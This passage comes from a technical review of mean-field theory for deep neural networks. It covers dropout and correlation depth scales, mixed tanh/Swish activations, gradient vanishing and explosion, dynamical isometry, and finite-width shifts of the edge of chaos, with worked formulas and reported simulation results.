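Dropout normally switches off different neurons for each of two inputs. Even identical inputs then produce different activations, so a correlation of one is no longer a fixed point. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that any amount of dropout has this effect. The sharp transition disappears, and the correlation depth scale stays finite for all weight and bias variances.

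Fernandez Sarmiento calculated how long it remains. The key quantity is the decorrelation h that one layer of dropout creates between two identical inputs. If each neuron stays on with probability r, the definition simplifies to

h = (1 − r)(1 − σ_b²/q*),

where q* is the fixed point with dropout. Without biases h is simply the fraction of neurons switched off. At the edge of chaos, the correlation settles where the new differences created by dropout balance the slow collapse. For a smooth activation function this means h = κε², so

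ε = √(h/κ) and ξ_c ≈ 1/(2√(κh)).

For functions with a kink, the collapse is proportional to ε^(3/2) instead. The final decorrelation is then proportional to h^(2/3), and the depth scale is proportional to h^(−1/3).

By these formulas, even one per cent dropout limits the depth scale to about 14 layers for tanh with q* = 0.5 and about seven for a ReLU at He initialisation. Reducing dropout tenfold increases the depth scale by a factor of 3.2 for tanh but only 2.2 for the ReLU.

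Fernandez Sarmiento measured the correlations between CIFAR-10 photographs in 12-layer ReLU networks. Before training, the correlations followed the mean-field recursion. With 0.1 per cent dropout, the predicted limit is 0.98, but 12 layers were too few to reach it, and the average correlation at the last layer was 0.90. Training lowered this to 0.76, which shows that a trained network can be far from the initial state the theory describes.

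The power laws also suggest concentrating dropout in a few layers. In a smooth network each layer's contribution to the decay rate is proportional to √h, so using twice the dropout in half the layers keeps the total the same but lengthens the depth scale by a factor of √2. This holds wherever the block of layers is, so Fernandez Sarmiento chose its position with a heuristic, that dropout near the input disturbs more of the later layers and so does more to prevent overfitting. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. This result supports the heuristic but doesn't test the power laws, under which the block's position makes no difference.

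### Mixing activation functions

Tanh makes signals shrink at its critical point because it saturates. Some other smooth functions, such as Swish, make small signals grow with depth when the weight variance offsets their slope at zero. Swish is z/(1 + e^(−z)) and resembles a ReLU without the kink. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, asked whether a network could balance the shrinking and growth by using both kinds of function.

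In their networks each neuron draws one of the two functions at random and keeps it. This differs from giving every neuron a weighted sum of tanh and Swish, because the square of a sum contains a cross term. With a random choice, the average squared activation is exactly the weighted average of the two separate values, so the variance map depends on the Swish fraction p in a simple way. For small q, the average squared activation is q − 2q² for tanh and q/4 + 3q²/16 for Swish. The q² terms cancel when

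3p/16 = 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 32/35, or about 91 per cent Swish. The same condition rules out a balance between a ReLU and either function. A ReLU has no q² term at all, so it cannot cancel the one from the other neurons.

The critical fraction of Swish is lower for larger signals. Lesser and Chowdhury calculated a first correction of −0.31q to this fraction, and in simulations with inputs of variance one, 20 layers and 500 neurons per layer, the signal kept a constant size at about 83 per cent Swish. They explain the shift by saying that larger inputs require more Swish, but this contradicts both the formula and the simulations.

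They also report that the growth factors for lengths and distances are close to one near this mixture. The mean-field formulas suggest that the match is approximate. If q is exactly one and the weight variance follows their rule, the signal keeps its size at 85 per cent Swish, while χ₁ equals one at 81 per cent. At 83 per cent, χ₁ is about 1.04, which would roughly double a small squared distance over 20 layers. Even with constant variance, the correlation of two inputs of equal length again tends towards 1/2 in the small-signal expansion, because Swish has a nonzero second derivative at the origin. The approach is exponential because q no longer shrinks with depth.

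Lesser and Chowdhury trained networks with different mixtures on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). A mixture gave higher test accuracy than either pure tanh or pure Swish. But these networks had only two hidden layers. By the paper's analysis, the depth needed to notice a departure from the critical mixture grows as 1/|p − p_c|, where p_c is the critical fraction, and shallower networks behave as if they were critical at any p. The mixtures may therefore have been more accurate for reasons unrelated to how signals travel through many layers.

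## When do gradients vanish or explode?

The backward pass multiplies a vector by the transposes of the forward pass's weight matrices, in reverse order. At infinite width, gradients vanish with depth if the growth factor χ₁ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. At finite width, the logarithm of the gradient's length follows its own random walk across layers. Even when the gradient's average length is stable, the network can shrink errors in most directions as they propagate backward.

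### The gradient as a matrix product

Let δₗ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the pre-activations zₗ, and let Dₗ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ'(zₗ). The chain rule gives

δₗ = Dₗ Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁,

and repeating it up to the last layer gives

δₗ = Dₗ Wₗ₊₁ᵀ Dₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₂ᵀ … W_Lᵀ δ_L.

Each weight's gradient is an entry of δₗ times an entry of hₗ₋₁, so the squared gradients over a weight matrix sum to ‖δₗ‖²‖hₗ₋₁‖².

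To average over the weights, Schoenholz and colleagues treated the matrices in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. This is an approximation, since the same weights also determine the slopes. Each entry of Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁ then has mean square σ_w²‖δₗ₊₁‖²/N, and multiplying by the average squared slope gives

E‖δₗ‖² = χ₁‖δₗ₊₁‖².

Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their average size at the edge of chaos. In the three tanh networks with q* = 0.5, 50 layers multiply the squared norm of the backward signal by 0.005, 1 and 52 respectively, the same factors by which they multiply a small squared distance in the forward pass. The factors match because a small change to a weight perturbs the pre-activations of its layer. If later layers erase that perturbation, the loss hardly changes, so the derivative is small.

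Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients on MNIST in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and weight variances σ_w² from 1 to 4. The squared gradient changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. The prediction fit less well near the critical point, and they attributed this mainly to the networks' finite width.

Training also requires the gradients for different inputs to point in partly similar directions. Schoenholz and colleagues found that the inner product of two such gradients changes at a rate set by the correlation depth scale, which is 27 layers in the chaotic tanh network. Over 50 layers, the inner product falls to 0.16 times its starting value while the gradients' squared lengths grow 52-fold. The cosine of the angle between the gradients therefore falls to 0.003 times its starting value, so they are almost orthogonal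 even as they explode.

In tanh networks with a steady signal, the weight gradients differ in size between early and late layers, because ‖hₗ₋₁‖ is constant across layers and ‖δₗ‖ is not. In a ReLU network without biases, the forward signal contributes a factor of (σ_w²/2)^(l−1) to the squared weight gradient at layer l, and the backward signal contributes a factor of (σ_w²/2)^(L−l). Their product is (σ_w²/2)^(L−1), which is the same for every layer. With 100 layers and σ_w² = 1.8, the squared gradients of all the weight matrices are about 0.00003 times as large as under He initialisation.

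### Recurrent and feedforward networks

Sussillo and Abbott argued that the classical analysis of vanishing gradients overstated the problem for feedforward networks because it dealt with recurrent ones. A recurrent network multiplies the backward signal by nearly the same matrix at every step. Whether the signal grows or shrinks depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change. If the largest eigenvalue has absolute value 1.02, the signal eventually grows by two per cent per step, or about 20,000-fold over 500 steps. If it is 0.98, the signal shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size over 500 steps.

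A feedforward network applies a new random matrix at each layer. One linear layer of 100 neurons typically changes the length of a vector by about seven per cent. If 500 layers all repeated the same seven per cent increase, the length would grow by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵. Independent changes partly cancel, so with the corrected weight scale the typical factor is only about five in either direction. The deviation of the log-norm grows in proportion to the square root of the depth, whereas a repeated error grows in proportion to the depth itself. (Sussillo and Abbott's introduction attributes the square root to the gradient's magnitude, but it belongs to the logarithm.)

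Both kinds of network remain exponentially sensitive to the overall scale of the weights, but they differ in what happens once the scale is right. Sussillo and Abbott expected training to destroy any careful tuning of a recurrent matrix's eigenvalues, though they excluded highly non-normal matrices from this argument. The eigenvectors of such matrices are far from perpendicular, so a vector can grow for many steps even if every eigenvalue has magnitude below one.

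### Why ReLU gates behave like coin flips

In a ReLU network every slope is one or zero, so Dₗ keeps some entries of the vector it multiplies and sets the rest to zero. The slopes depend on the weights, but Hanin and Nica proved that, for a single input and at any width, we can replace them with independent coin flips without changing the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values.

The proof uses the random signs described earlier, which leave the distribution of the network unchanged. For each neuron a, ξₐ is the sign on its bias and incoming weights, and ηₐ is the sign on its outgoing weights. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

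Suppose neuron a in the first layer had a pre-activation of 0.3. Its new pre-activation is 0.3 if ξₐ = +1 and −0.3 if ξₐ = −1. Whatever the original weights were, exactly one of the two signs opens the gate, so the gate is open with probability 1/2, independently of those weights.

The signs also appear in the Jacobian as a factor ξₐηₐ multiplying row a of the original weight matrix. Given ξₐ, which determines the gate, ηₐ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the product ξₐηₐ is too, and it is independent of the gate. Multiplying a row of symmetric random weights by an independent sign does not change their distribution.

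The signs in the first layer and the original weights together determine the vector that enters the second layer. The new signs ξ in that layer again open or close each gate with equal probability, and the same argument applies to each subsequent layer through the last. The signs η on the final outputs do not affect any length or singular value.

With independent gates and Gaussian weights, each backward step multiplies the squared norm of the backward signal by a random factor with the same distribution as in the forward pass. The signal therefore has the same drift and step variance as the activations, and the log-normal theorem applies to it. This assumes that the error vector δ_L does not depend on the weights, but in training it does, through the network's output.

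### Narrow and wide networks compared

*Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) studies the individual entries of the Jacobian, each the derivative of one output with respect to one input. In a ReLU network whose weights have variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, the mean square of an entry is exactly one over the network's input dimension, at any depth. The mean fourth power grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths. For Gaussian weights, Hanin's bounds place the coefficient in the exponent between ½ and 18. Each hidden layer of width N contributes a factor of exactly 1 + 5/N, and multiplying these factors shows that the coefficient is close to 5 when the layers are wide.

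Large fluctuations between networks mean that no single learning rate chosen in advance suits most random draws. Hanin calls this the annealed form of the problem. Each network might still have a learning rate that suits all its weights, so Hanin also considered the empirical variance of the squared entries within a single Jacobian, and called large values of it the quenched form. Its average over networks is exponential in the same sum of reciprocal widths. Both forms can be avoided as layers are added only if the infinite sum converges, so the layers must widen with depth. Widths proportional to the layer index are not quite enough, because the sum then grows logarithmically.

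The table compares two ReLU networks, each with 50 hidden layers and He initialisation. The lengths are calculated from the leading-order walk, and the last two rows from the coin-flip model with Gaussian weights.

| | Width 50 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of reciprocal widths | 1 | 0.1 |
| Typical length of the backward signal, relative to its start | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Range for about two thirds of networks | 0.09 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 1.3 |
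| Average fourth power of a Jacobian entry, divided by the square of its mean square | 700 | 9.9 |
| Average fourth power, divided by the average product of two squared entries of the same Jacobian | 18 | 8.6 |

Hanin inferred from the empirical variance that derivatives in a typical deep, narrow network vary over several orders of magnitude. The last row suggests a milder conclusion. A network whose whole Jacobian is ten times larger has an empirical variance 10,000 times larger, even if its entries are no more uneven. Dividing by the product of two entries from different rows and columns of the same Jacobian removes this common scale. The ratio is then about

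18/(1 + 2e^(−6L/N)),

which rises from 6 at infinite width to a limit of 18. Most of the exponential growth therefore comes from differences in scale between networks, and a learning rate fitted to one network could compensate for those. The calculation covers derivatives with respect to the inputs, however, and says nothing about how gradients differ between the weights of different layers.

For a fixed depth and a fixed total number of neurons, equal widths minimise the sum of the reciprocals of the widths. Fifty layers of 50 neurons have a sum of 1, but if the widths alternate between 25 and 75, the sum is 1.33. Hanin shows that equal widths also approximately minimise the sum for a fixed number of weights.

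### From the average to the whole spectrum

A matrix turns a sphere of unit vectors into an ellipsoid, and the matrix's singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. At infinite width, the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian is χ₁^L. At the edge of chaos this mean equals one, so the squared length of a randomly chosen error vector is preserved on average. Some error vectors may still shrink almost to nothing while others grow.

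Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, showed that as a linear network with Gaussian weights gets deeper, most singular values of the product of its weight matrices become tiny and a few become very large. The network still preserves the length of a typical vector because it has a small component along each of the few amplified directions. Hanin and Nica cite a limit law for these products, in which the L-th root of a singular value, where L is the number of layers, has density 2x between 0 and 1. At 100 layers, half the singular values are then below about 10⁻¹⁵, while the largest is about 17. The product transmits almost nothing of an error that lies in the suppressed directions.

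Saxe and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, which they called dynamical isometry. It requires as many singular values as possible to lie in a narrow range around a common value of order one. Orthogonal weights achieve this perfectly in a linear network with σ_w² = 1, because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal and all its singular values equal one.

In nonlinear networks the slopes also distort the signal. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the spectrum with free probability, a theory of large random matrices in which a property called freeness plays the part of independence. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, extended the calculation to other activation functions. At the edge of chaos, the variance of the squared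 singular values is

L(μ₂/μ₁² − 1 + s),

where μ₁ is the average squared slope, μ₂ is the average fourth power of the slope, and s is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones. The weights and the slopes thus make separate contributions, and orthogonal weights remove the first.

| Activation | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | L | 0 |
| ReLU | 2L | L |
| Hard tanh, q* = 0.5 | 1.19L | 0.19L |
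| Hard tanh, q* = 0.1 | 1.002L | 0.0016L |

A ReLU network cannot reach dynamical isometry with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. About half the slopes in each layer are zero, so the layer zeroes about half the directions even if its weights stretch them all equally. For hard tanh, the fraction of neurons on the flat parts shrinks as the signal gets smaller. With orthogonal weights and q* = 0.1, the variance of the squared singular values is only 0.16 after 100 layers. With Gaussian weights, no choice of q* brings this variance below the depth L, and the largest squared singular value also grows in proportion to L.

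Hanin doubted that the extreme singular values are the right measure. They describe the worst case, and it is unclear how closely the error vectors in training align with the worst directions. The size of a weight update depends more directly on the Jacobian's entries. The infinite-width formulas describe the bulk of the spectrum, not individual singular values. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) gives conditions under which the ordered singular values move apart at finite depth. In narrow ReLU networks, the entry ratio's limit of 18 reflects such a separation, because a Jacobian with a single dominant singular value has that ratio.

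### The slow decay at the critical point

Combette and colleagues conclude that orthogonal weights cannot produce dynamical isometry at the small-signal end of the tanh boundary (σ_w² = 1, zero biases), even though the activation function is almost linear there. They attribute this to all the singular values drifting towards zero. Pennington and colleagues had assumed that q settles within a few layers, but at this endpoint it decays slowly and is about 1/(2l) at layer l. For small q, the average squared slope of tanh is about 1 − 2q, so each layer multiplies the mean squared singular value by about 1 − 1/l. The product over L layers therefore falls in proportion to 1/L.

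Orthogonal weights still make the decay much more even. Variation in the slopes at layer l contributes a relative variance of order 1/l², and the sum over layers stays bounded as depth increases. The spread of the squared singular values therefore shrinks as fast as their mean. Gaussian weights add the same relative variance at every layer, so the spread falls only as 1/√L and grows relative to the mean.

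Combette and colleagues tested this in sine networks. With 256 neurons per layer, the mean squared singular value fell as 1/l, as predicted. The theory stayed accurate through all 256 layers with orthogonal weights, but became inaccurate with Gaussian weights once the depth was comparable to the width. They also found that the spread of the singular values falls with the square root of the ratio of output width to hidden width. In a network with few outputs, errors propagate back from only a few directions, so fewer singular values have to stay close together.

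The negative result concerns infinite depth, and small inputs postpone the decay. At the endpoint, each tanh layer multiplies q by about 1 − 2q, the same factor as for the mean squared singular value. After L layers, with starting value q₀, the mean squared singular value is therefore about

1/(1 + 2q₀L).

For 100 layers this is 0.05 at q₀ = 0.1 and 0.83 at q₀ = 0.001. At q₀ = 0.001, the squared singular values vary by only about three per cent around their mean if the weights are orthogonal, but their standard deviation is ten times their mean if the weights are Gaussian. Reducing q₀ can therefore bring an orthogonal network of fixed depth arbitrarily close to isometry, but it also makes the network almost linear.

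Saxe and colleagues had found good conditioning in simulations of orthogonal tanh networks with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons. At σ_w = 0.9, no singular value can exceed 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003. At σ_w = 1, a substantial fraction of the singular values stayed within a range of order one, and at σ_w = 1.1 the spread was still mild compared with that of Gaussian linear networks. They suggested initialising networks just above the edge, where the extra gain offsets the damping from tanh.

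### Rescaling the network

*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) argues that gradient size is a poor measure of how hard a network is to train. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged for every input, but makes the first layer's weight gradients ten times smaller and the second layer's ten times larger. Suitable factors at each layer can make the Jacobians grow at any exponential rate without changing the function the network computes. Training can also proceed exactly as before if each layer's learning rate is multiplied by c², where c is the factor applied to that layer's weights.

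They proposed the gradient scale coefficient, which compares relative changes. For layer k and the output it is

(root-mean-square singular value of the Jacobian) × ‖hₖ‖/‖h_L‖.

If a small random change alters hₖ by one per cent, the output changes by a percentage roughly equal to the coefficient. Rescaling the layers leaves the coefficient unchanged, because it changes the Jacobian and the ratio of lengths by factors that cancel.

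This measure shows whether rescaling the layers could remove the growth or decay of gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, the weight variance changes the Jacobian's average size and the growth of the activations by the same factor, so the mean-field coefficient is one at any σ_w². The vanishing gradients at σ_w² = 1.8 therefore come only from the layers' scale, though they are still a serious problem for plain gradient descent with a single learning rate. In a tanh network with a steady signal, the activation norm is constant and the squared coefficient is χ₁^(L−k). When χ₁ > 1, the coefficient grows with L−k, and no rescaling of the layers can remove that growth.

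Philipp and colleagues argued that a large coefficient should make training difficult because the coefficient, when computed for the loss, limits the useful size of an update. If a random update changes a layer's weights by a fraction larger than one over the coefficient, then under the linear approximation behind gradient descent the loss would change by more than its entire value, so the approximation has probably failed. They searched for the best learning rate for each layer in four types of 51-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the resulting relative updates stayed below this limit, apart from a few outliers.

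They also measured the coefficient in random networks with 50 layers of 100 neurons. It grew almost exponentially in three of the four networks with normalisation layers and in those with SELU, an activation function designed to keep the mean and variance of activations constant. It did not explode in plain ReLU or tanh networks with standard weight variances. Mean-field theory explains the SELU result. With weight variance 1/N and a signal of variance one, χ₁ is 1.07, so the squared coefficient grows about 32-fold over 50 layers while the activations stay the same size.

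## Where does the edge of chaos lie when the width is finite?

Mean-field theory puts the edge of chaos at χ₁ = 1, but only for infinitely wide layers. At finite width, each layer multiplies the norm and the distance between two inputs by random factors. When χ₁ = 1, this distance shrinks in most networks, so the weights must be slightly larger to preserve it. Caesar calculated that for tanh networks of width N with σ_b² = 0.05, the critical weight variance rises by about 7.9/N, which is 0.12 at a width of 64 and 0.008 at a width of 1,000.

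### Conflicting results

Earlier calculations had found no shift. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) used statistical field theory to calculate how strongly the signal from one input at one depth of a random network correlates with the same signal at another depth. They expanded the result in powers of the depth-to-width ratio. The first correction changed the number of layers over which the correlation decays but did not move the critical point. They advised scepticism about the lack of a shift, because their expansion requires small weights and breaks down at the critical point. They also cited an earlier experiment with 784 neurons per layer and σ_b² = 0.05, in which the transition seemed to lie at a weight variance of about 1.55, well below the mean-field value of 1.76.

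Terin (2025), in *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields*, used a different field theory and also found no shift in the critical point at the order considered, though higher orders might produce one. However, in the formula for a linear test case, the main term grows as 1/x near the critical point and the correction as 1/x², where x is the distance from that point. Terin describes the correction as regular there, but it grows faster than the main term, so the expansion cannot show whether the critical point moves.

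Simulations gave a different picture, although they did not all measure the same quantity. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance between nearly identical inputs through 100,000 layers of tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.09. In the narrowest networks, the Lyapunov exponent of this distance was negative at every weight scale they tried, so these networks showed no chaotic phase. The exponent rose with width, and in wide networks it changed sign very close to the mean-field critical point, a weight variance of about 1.95. At 50 neurons per layer, the exponent was already near its infinite-width limit across the whole range of weight scales.

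Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, looked for the transition in networks with 1,000 layers and between 25 and 1,600 neurons per layer. The critical coupling fell with the width N roughly as N^(−0.545). Their fit approaches 0.008 for very wide networks, whereas σ_w² would approach a value of order one, so their coupling is evidently not σ_w². If it is proportional to the standard deviation of the unscaled weights, mean-field theory gives a decline as N^(−1/2). Only the remaining decline, about 16 per cent between the narrowest and widest networks, would then be an effect of finite width.

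D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation* that the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes is a fractal when the width is finite, so a smooth line can describe it only on average over networks. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) concerns a different line, along which the network's response to its input peaks. This line meets the edge of chaos only at σ_w² = 1 with zero biases.

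### The walk of the distance

Caesar's calculation extends the log-norm walk to two inputs. Let D be the squared distance between their pre-activation vectors, divided by N. If the inputs are close together, their pre-activations at neuron j differ by √D ηⱼ, where ηⱼ is a standard Gaussian number, and one layer changes the logarithm of D by

s = ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σⱼ φ'(zⱼ)²ηⱼ²].

In an infinitely wide layer, the average in brackets equals the mean squared slope, μ₁, and every step is exactly ln χ₁. In a layer of N neurons the average fluctuates, and to order 1/N Caesar found

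drift = ln χ₁ + a₁/N,  step variance = b₁/N.

The numbers a₁ and b₁ depend on the activation function and the position on the line, but not on the width. Since successive steps are slightly correlated, b₁ includes those correlations. On the mean-field line at σ_b² = 0.05, where σ_w² = 1.76 and q* = 0.57, a₁ is −1.68 and b₁ is 3.99 for tanh. Evaluating Caesar's formula numerically at this point splits a₁ into three parts:

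| Source | Contribution to a₁ |
|---|---|
| Fluctuation of the average over neurons | −1.51 |
| Alignment of the difference with the signal | −0.40 |
| Fluctuation of the signal size | +0.23 |
| Total | −1.68 |

The largest part has the same origin as the negative drift of the norm, and it lowers the drift by half the relative variance of the average. Each term φ'(zⱼ)²ηⱼ² has mean μ₁ and mean square 3μ₂, where μ₂ is the average fourth power of the slope and the 3 is the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian. The contribution to a₁ is therefore

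−½(3μ₂/μ₁² − 1).

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so μ₂ ≥ μ₁² and this contribution is at most −1 for any activation function. It equals −1 for a linear network and −5/2 for a ReLU network. These values match the coefficients of the single-input drift because the distance and the norm follow the same kind of walk in both networks.

The other two parts appear only when the slope depends on the size of the signal. When the difference vector points partly along the signal or partly against it, its largest entries tend to fall on neurons with large pre-activations, where tanh is flattest, so the distance shrinks more than usual. This effect depends on the square of the alignment, so it does not average out even though the alignment itself averages to zero.

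Fluctuations in the signal size have the opposite effect and raise the average of log μ₁. The variance map for tanh is concave, so the fluctuations slightly lower the average signal size, and tanh is steeper for smaller signals. Log μ₁ is also a convex function of signal size, which raises its average further. These increases are too small to change the sign of a₁, which goes from −1.02 at q* = 0.02 to −2.05 at q* = 1 along the tanh line.

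### From the drift to the shift

The typical distance stays constant where the drift is zero, which requires

ln χ₁ = −a₁/N.

The right-hand side is positive, so χ₁ must exceed one. To find the corresponding weight variance, we need the rate at which ln χ₁ rises with σ_w² at a fixed bias variance. Larger weights stretch differences directly, which contributes 1/σ_w², or 0.57 at the point in the table. But they also enlarge the steady signal and push more neurons onto the flat part of tanh, which takes away 0.35. The net rate is about 0.21, and the shift is

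Δσ_w² ≈ 1.68/(0.213N) ≈ 7.9/N.

Saturation thus makes the shift nearly three times as large as it would be if the signal size stayed the same.

At zero bias the two effects cancel at the start of the line, where σ_w² = 1, and ln χ₁ rises only as (σ_w² − 1)²/3. Close to this point a₁ is about −1, so the condition becomes

σ_w² − 1 ≈ √(3/N).

The shift therefore falls as N^(−1/2) instead of 1/N, so it is larger and remains noticeable at greater widths. This estimate is rather low for ordinary networks. Solving the condition without expanding ln χ₁ gives a critical weight variance of 1.31 at a width of 64 and 1.13 at 256.

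### Tests of the theory

Caesar simulated the walk without drawing any weight matrices. For Gaussian weights, three averages over one layer completely determine the distribution of the next layer's pre-activations: the mean square of the signal, the squared distance, and the covariance between signal and difference. A program can therefore simulate the walk exactly at any width by calculating these averages, drawing N new pairs of pre-activations from the resulting distribution, and repeating.

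Along the mean-field line, the measured drift agreed with a₁/N to within two per cent at widths of 64 and 256, for q* between 0.02 and 1. Caesar located the shifted edge by finding the weight variance at which the measured drift changed sign. At widths of 256 and above, this variance matched the formula within the statistical error. At a width of 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, the formula gives a shift of 0.12 and the simulation gave 0.14. The relative error falls as 1/N, as expected if it comes from the next term of the expansion.

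The expansion fails if the signal size takes too long to settle, because its fluctuations then accumulate over many layers and are no longer small. For tanh this happens when q* is not much larger than 1/(2N). At a width of 16 and q* = 0.02, the predicted drift is −1.02/N, but the measured drift was −0.64/N. The value of a₁ assumes Gaussian weights. Other distributions add a term of the same order, which Caesar did not evaluate for tanh.

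Orthogonal weights test the mechanism because they remove much of the randomness without moving the mean-field line. The theory predicts a₁ = −0.51 at σ_b² = 0.05, about three tenths of the Gaussian value, and the measured shift was about four times smaller than with Gaussian weights. The direction and rough size of the change support the theory. But the measured drift and shift were 13 to 18 per cent smaller than the theory predicts for orthogonal weights, and Caesar could not explain the gap. One possible cause is that a single pre-activation is not exactly Gaussian when the weights are orthogonal, and the theory omits the resulting correction.

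Many pairs of inputs pass through the same network, so Caesar also measured how much the distances within these pairs vary together. In 1,000 tanh networks of width 64, each given 200 pairs of nearby inputs, the average log squared distance after 200 layers was −5.29, compared with a predicted −5.24. Differences in weights between networks, which shift the distances of all pairs in a network up or down together, accounted for 40 per cent of the variance, and differences between pairs within a network accounted for the other 60 per cent. The distance shrank for 93 per cent of all pairs, although mean-field theory predicts a constant distance at the edge of chaos.

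At the shifted edge the walk has no drift, so the probability that the distance stays above its starting value for at least n layers falls as n^(−1/2). Caesar calls such a run of layers an avalanche. The distributions of avalanche duration and size then follow power laws with exponents of 3/2 and 4/3. For avalanches of the signal itself, *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* reports exponents of 1.53 and 1.34 after extrapolating to large widths, which fits a driftless walk.

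### Gradients

The same shift applies to the backward pass. A Jacobian and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch a randomly directed vector by factors with the same distribution. If the output error points in a random direction, the backward pass therefore scales its squared length by a factor with the same distribution as the factor by which the forward pass scales a small squared distance. This argument holds at every width and for every weight distribution, without Schoenholz and colleagues' assumption that the matrices of the two passes are independent.

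Caesar confirmed it with explicit weight matrices in tanh networks of width 64 and σ_b² = 0.05. The median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the mean-field line and 0.83 times on the corrected line. The small remaining loss on the corrected line comes mainly from using the linear formula for the shift.

The error vector in real training depends on the network's output, so its direction is not strictly random. To check whether this matters, Caesar attached a random output layer for classifying MNIST digits and sent the gradient of the actual loss backward. The gradient's drift was −1.69/N, compared with −1.70/N for a random vector in the same networks. The two values agree within their uncertainties, at least before training begins.

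### Two critical points

Caesar attributes the conflicting results to the typical distance and the average distance having different critical points. On the mean-field line, the typical squared distance shrinks because a₁ is negative. If D is log-normal, the average over networks grows at a rate of about (a₁ + b₁/2)/N per layer, because rare networks with very large distances dominate it. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, this rate is +0.32/N. Preserving the average therefore requires a weight variance about 1.5/N below the mean-field value, by the same linear estimate as before.

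The growth rate is approximate because it depends on the tail of the distribution. In simulations of Gaussian tanh networks with at least 64 neurons per layer, the average grew at every point tested, at rates between about 0.1/N and 0.8/N. At a width of 16, some estimated rates were slightly negative, probably because the samples contained too few of the rare networks.

Grosvenor and Jefferson calculated averages over networks, as did Terin, so they had no reason to find the upward shift. A first-order expansion would also hide the downward shift. If a shift of order 1/N multiplies an average by e^(cl/N) after l layers, the expansion contains only 1 + cl/N, which looks like an ordinary finite-width correction. The exponential growth becomes visible only when the depth is comparable to the width.

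Tamai and colleagues measured a Lyapunov exponent, which describes typical networks, and their results fit an upward shift that fades with width. They also fitted the average decorrelation of two inputs and found that it decayed faster than in mean-field theory, with an extra decay rate proportional to 1/N. This is consistent with the growing average, which concerns inputs that are extremely close together. At larger distances, each layer also subtracts κε², where ε is the decorrelation. Fluctuations raise the average of ε² above the square of the average, which speeds up the decay.

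Terin also simulated networks with 40 layers of 200 neurons and no biases, and found the transition near the mean-field threshold. These simulations averaged the logarithm of the growth, so they too tracked the typical distance. At that width, Caesar's theory predicts a transition at 2.025 instead of 2 for ReLU, a difference that would be easy to miss, and at about 1.15 instead of 1 for tanh. The tanh shift might explain part of the small deviations that Terin attributes to finite width and depth.

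The experiment that Grosvenor and Jefferson cited found the transition 0.21 below the mean-field value at a width of 784, and this result remains unexplained. At that width, Caesar's theory predicts an upward shift of 0.010 for the typical distance and a downward shift of roughly 0.002 for the average distance, and both are far too small to account for the result.

The shift can also be hard to see in a single network. The average step over L layers has a standard deviation of √(b₁/(NL)) across networks. At σ_b² = 0.05, this random variation exceeds the systematic drift of 1.68/N unless the depth is more than about 1.4 times the width.

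### Where on the line to sit

The zero-drift condition holds along a line. Moving along this line to a larger q* lets the network compute more nonlinear functions but also increases κ, which governs how fast differences between inputs disappear.

Caesar measured this effect in tanh networks on the mean-field line. Each network received 128 pairs of inputs, with decorrelations spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. On a log-log plot of output decorrelation against input decorrelation, the pairs scatter around a curve. If the curve is steep and the scatter is small, the similarity of the inputs can still be inferred from the outputs. Caesar treated the curve as a signal and the scatter as Gaussian noise, and calculated how many bits per pair such a channel could carry. This number is only a proxy for the true information, but changing the type of curve barely affected it.

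With 40 layers, the information stayed constant up to a q* of between 0.1 and 0.3 and then fell. On this plateau it matched the value for a linear network of the same width, so small signals did not get lost in the random fluctuations. The height of the plateau depended only on the ratio of width to depth and was close to

½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits.

For 40 layers, the measured values were 0.81 bits at a width of 64 and 2.01 bits at 512. For ReLU networks with He initialisation, in which inputs converge faster, the values were 0.36 and 1.24 bits.

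The decline began at κL ≈ 2, when the ratio between the largest and smallest decorrelations had shrunk by a factor of about e, which Caesar calls a compression of one nat. Under the mean-field formula ε_L = ε₀/(1 + κε₀L), a decorrelation of 1 falls to a third at κL = 2, while one of 0.001 hardly changes, so their ratio shrinks about threefold. Caesar recommends the largest q* that keeps compression over the whole depth within one nat. For tanh this is 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96, and in very deep networks it falls as 1/√L. Caesar's threshold is empirical, whereas Hayou and colleagues had suggested κL ≈ 1 on theoretical grounds.

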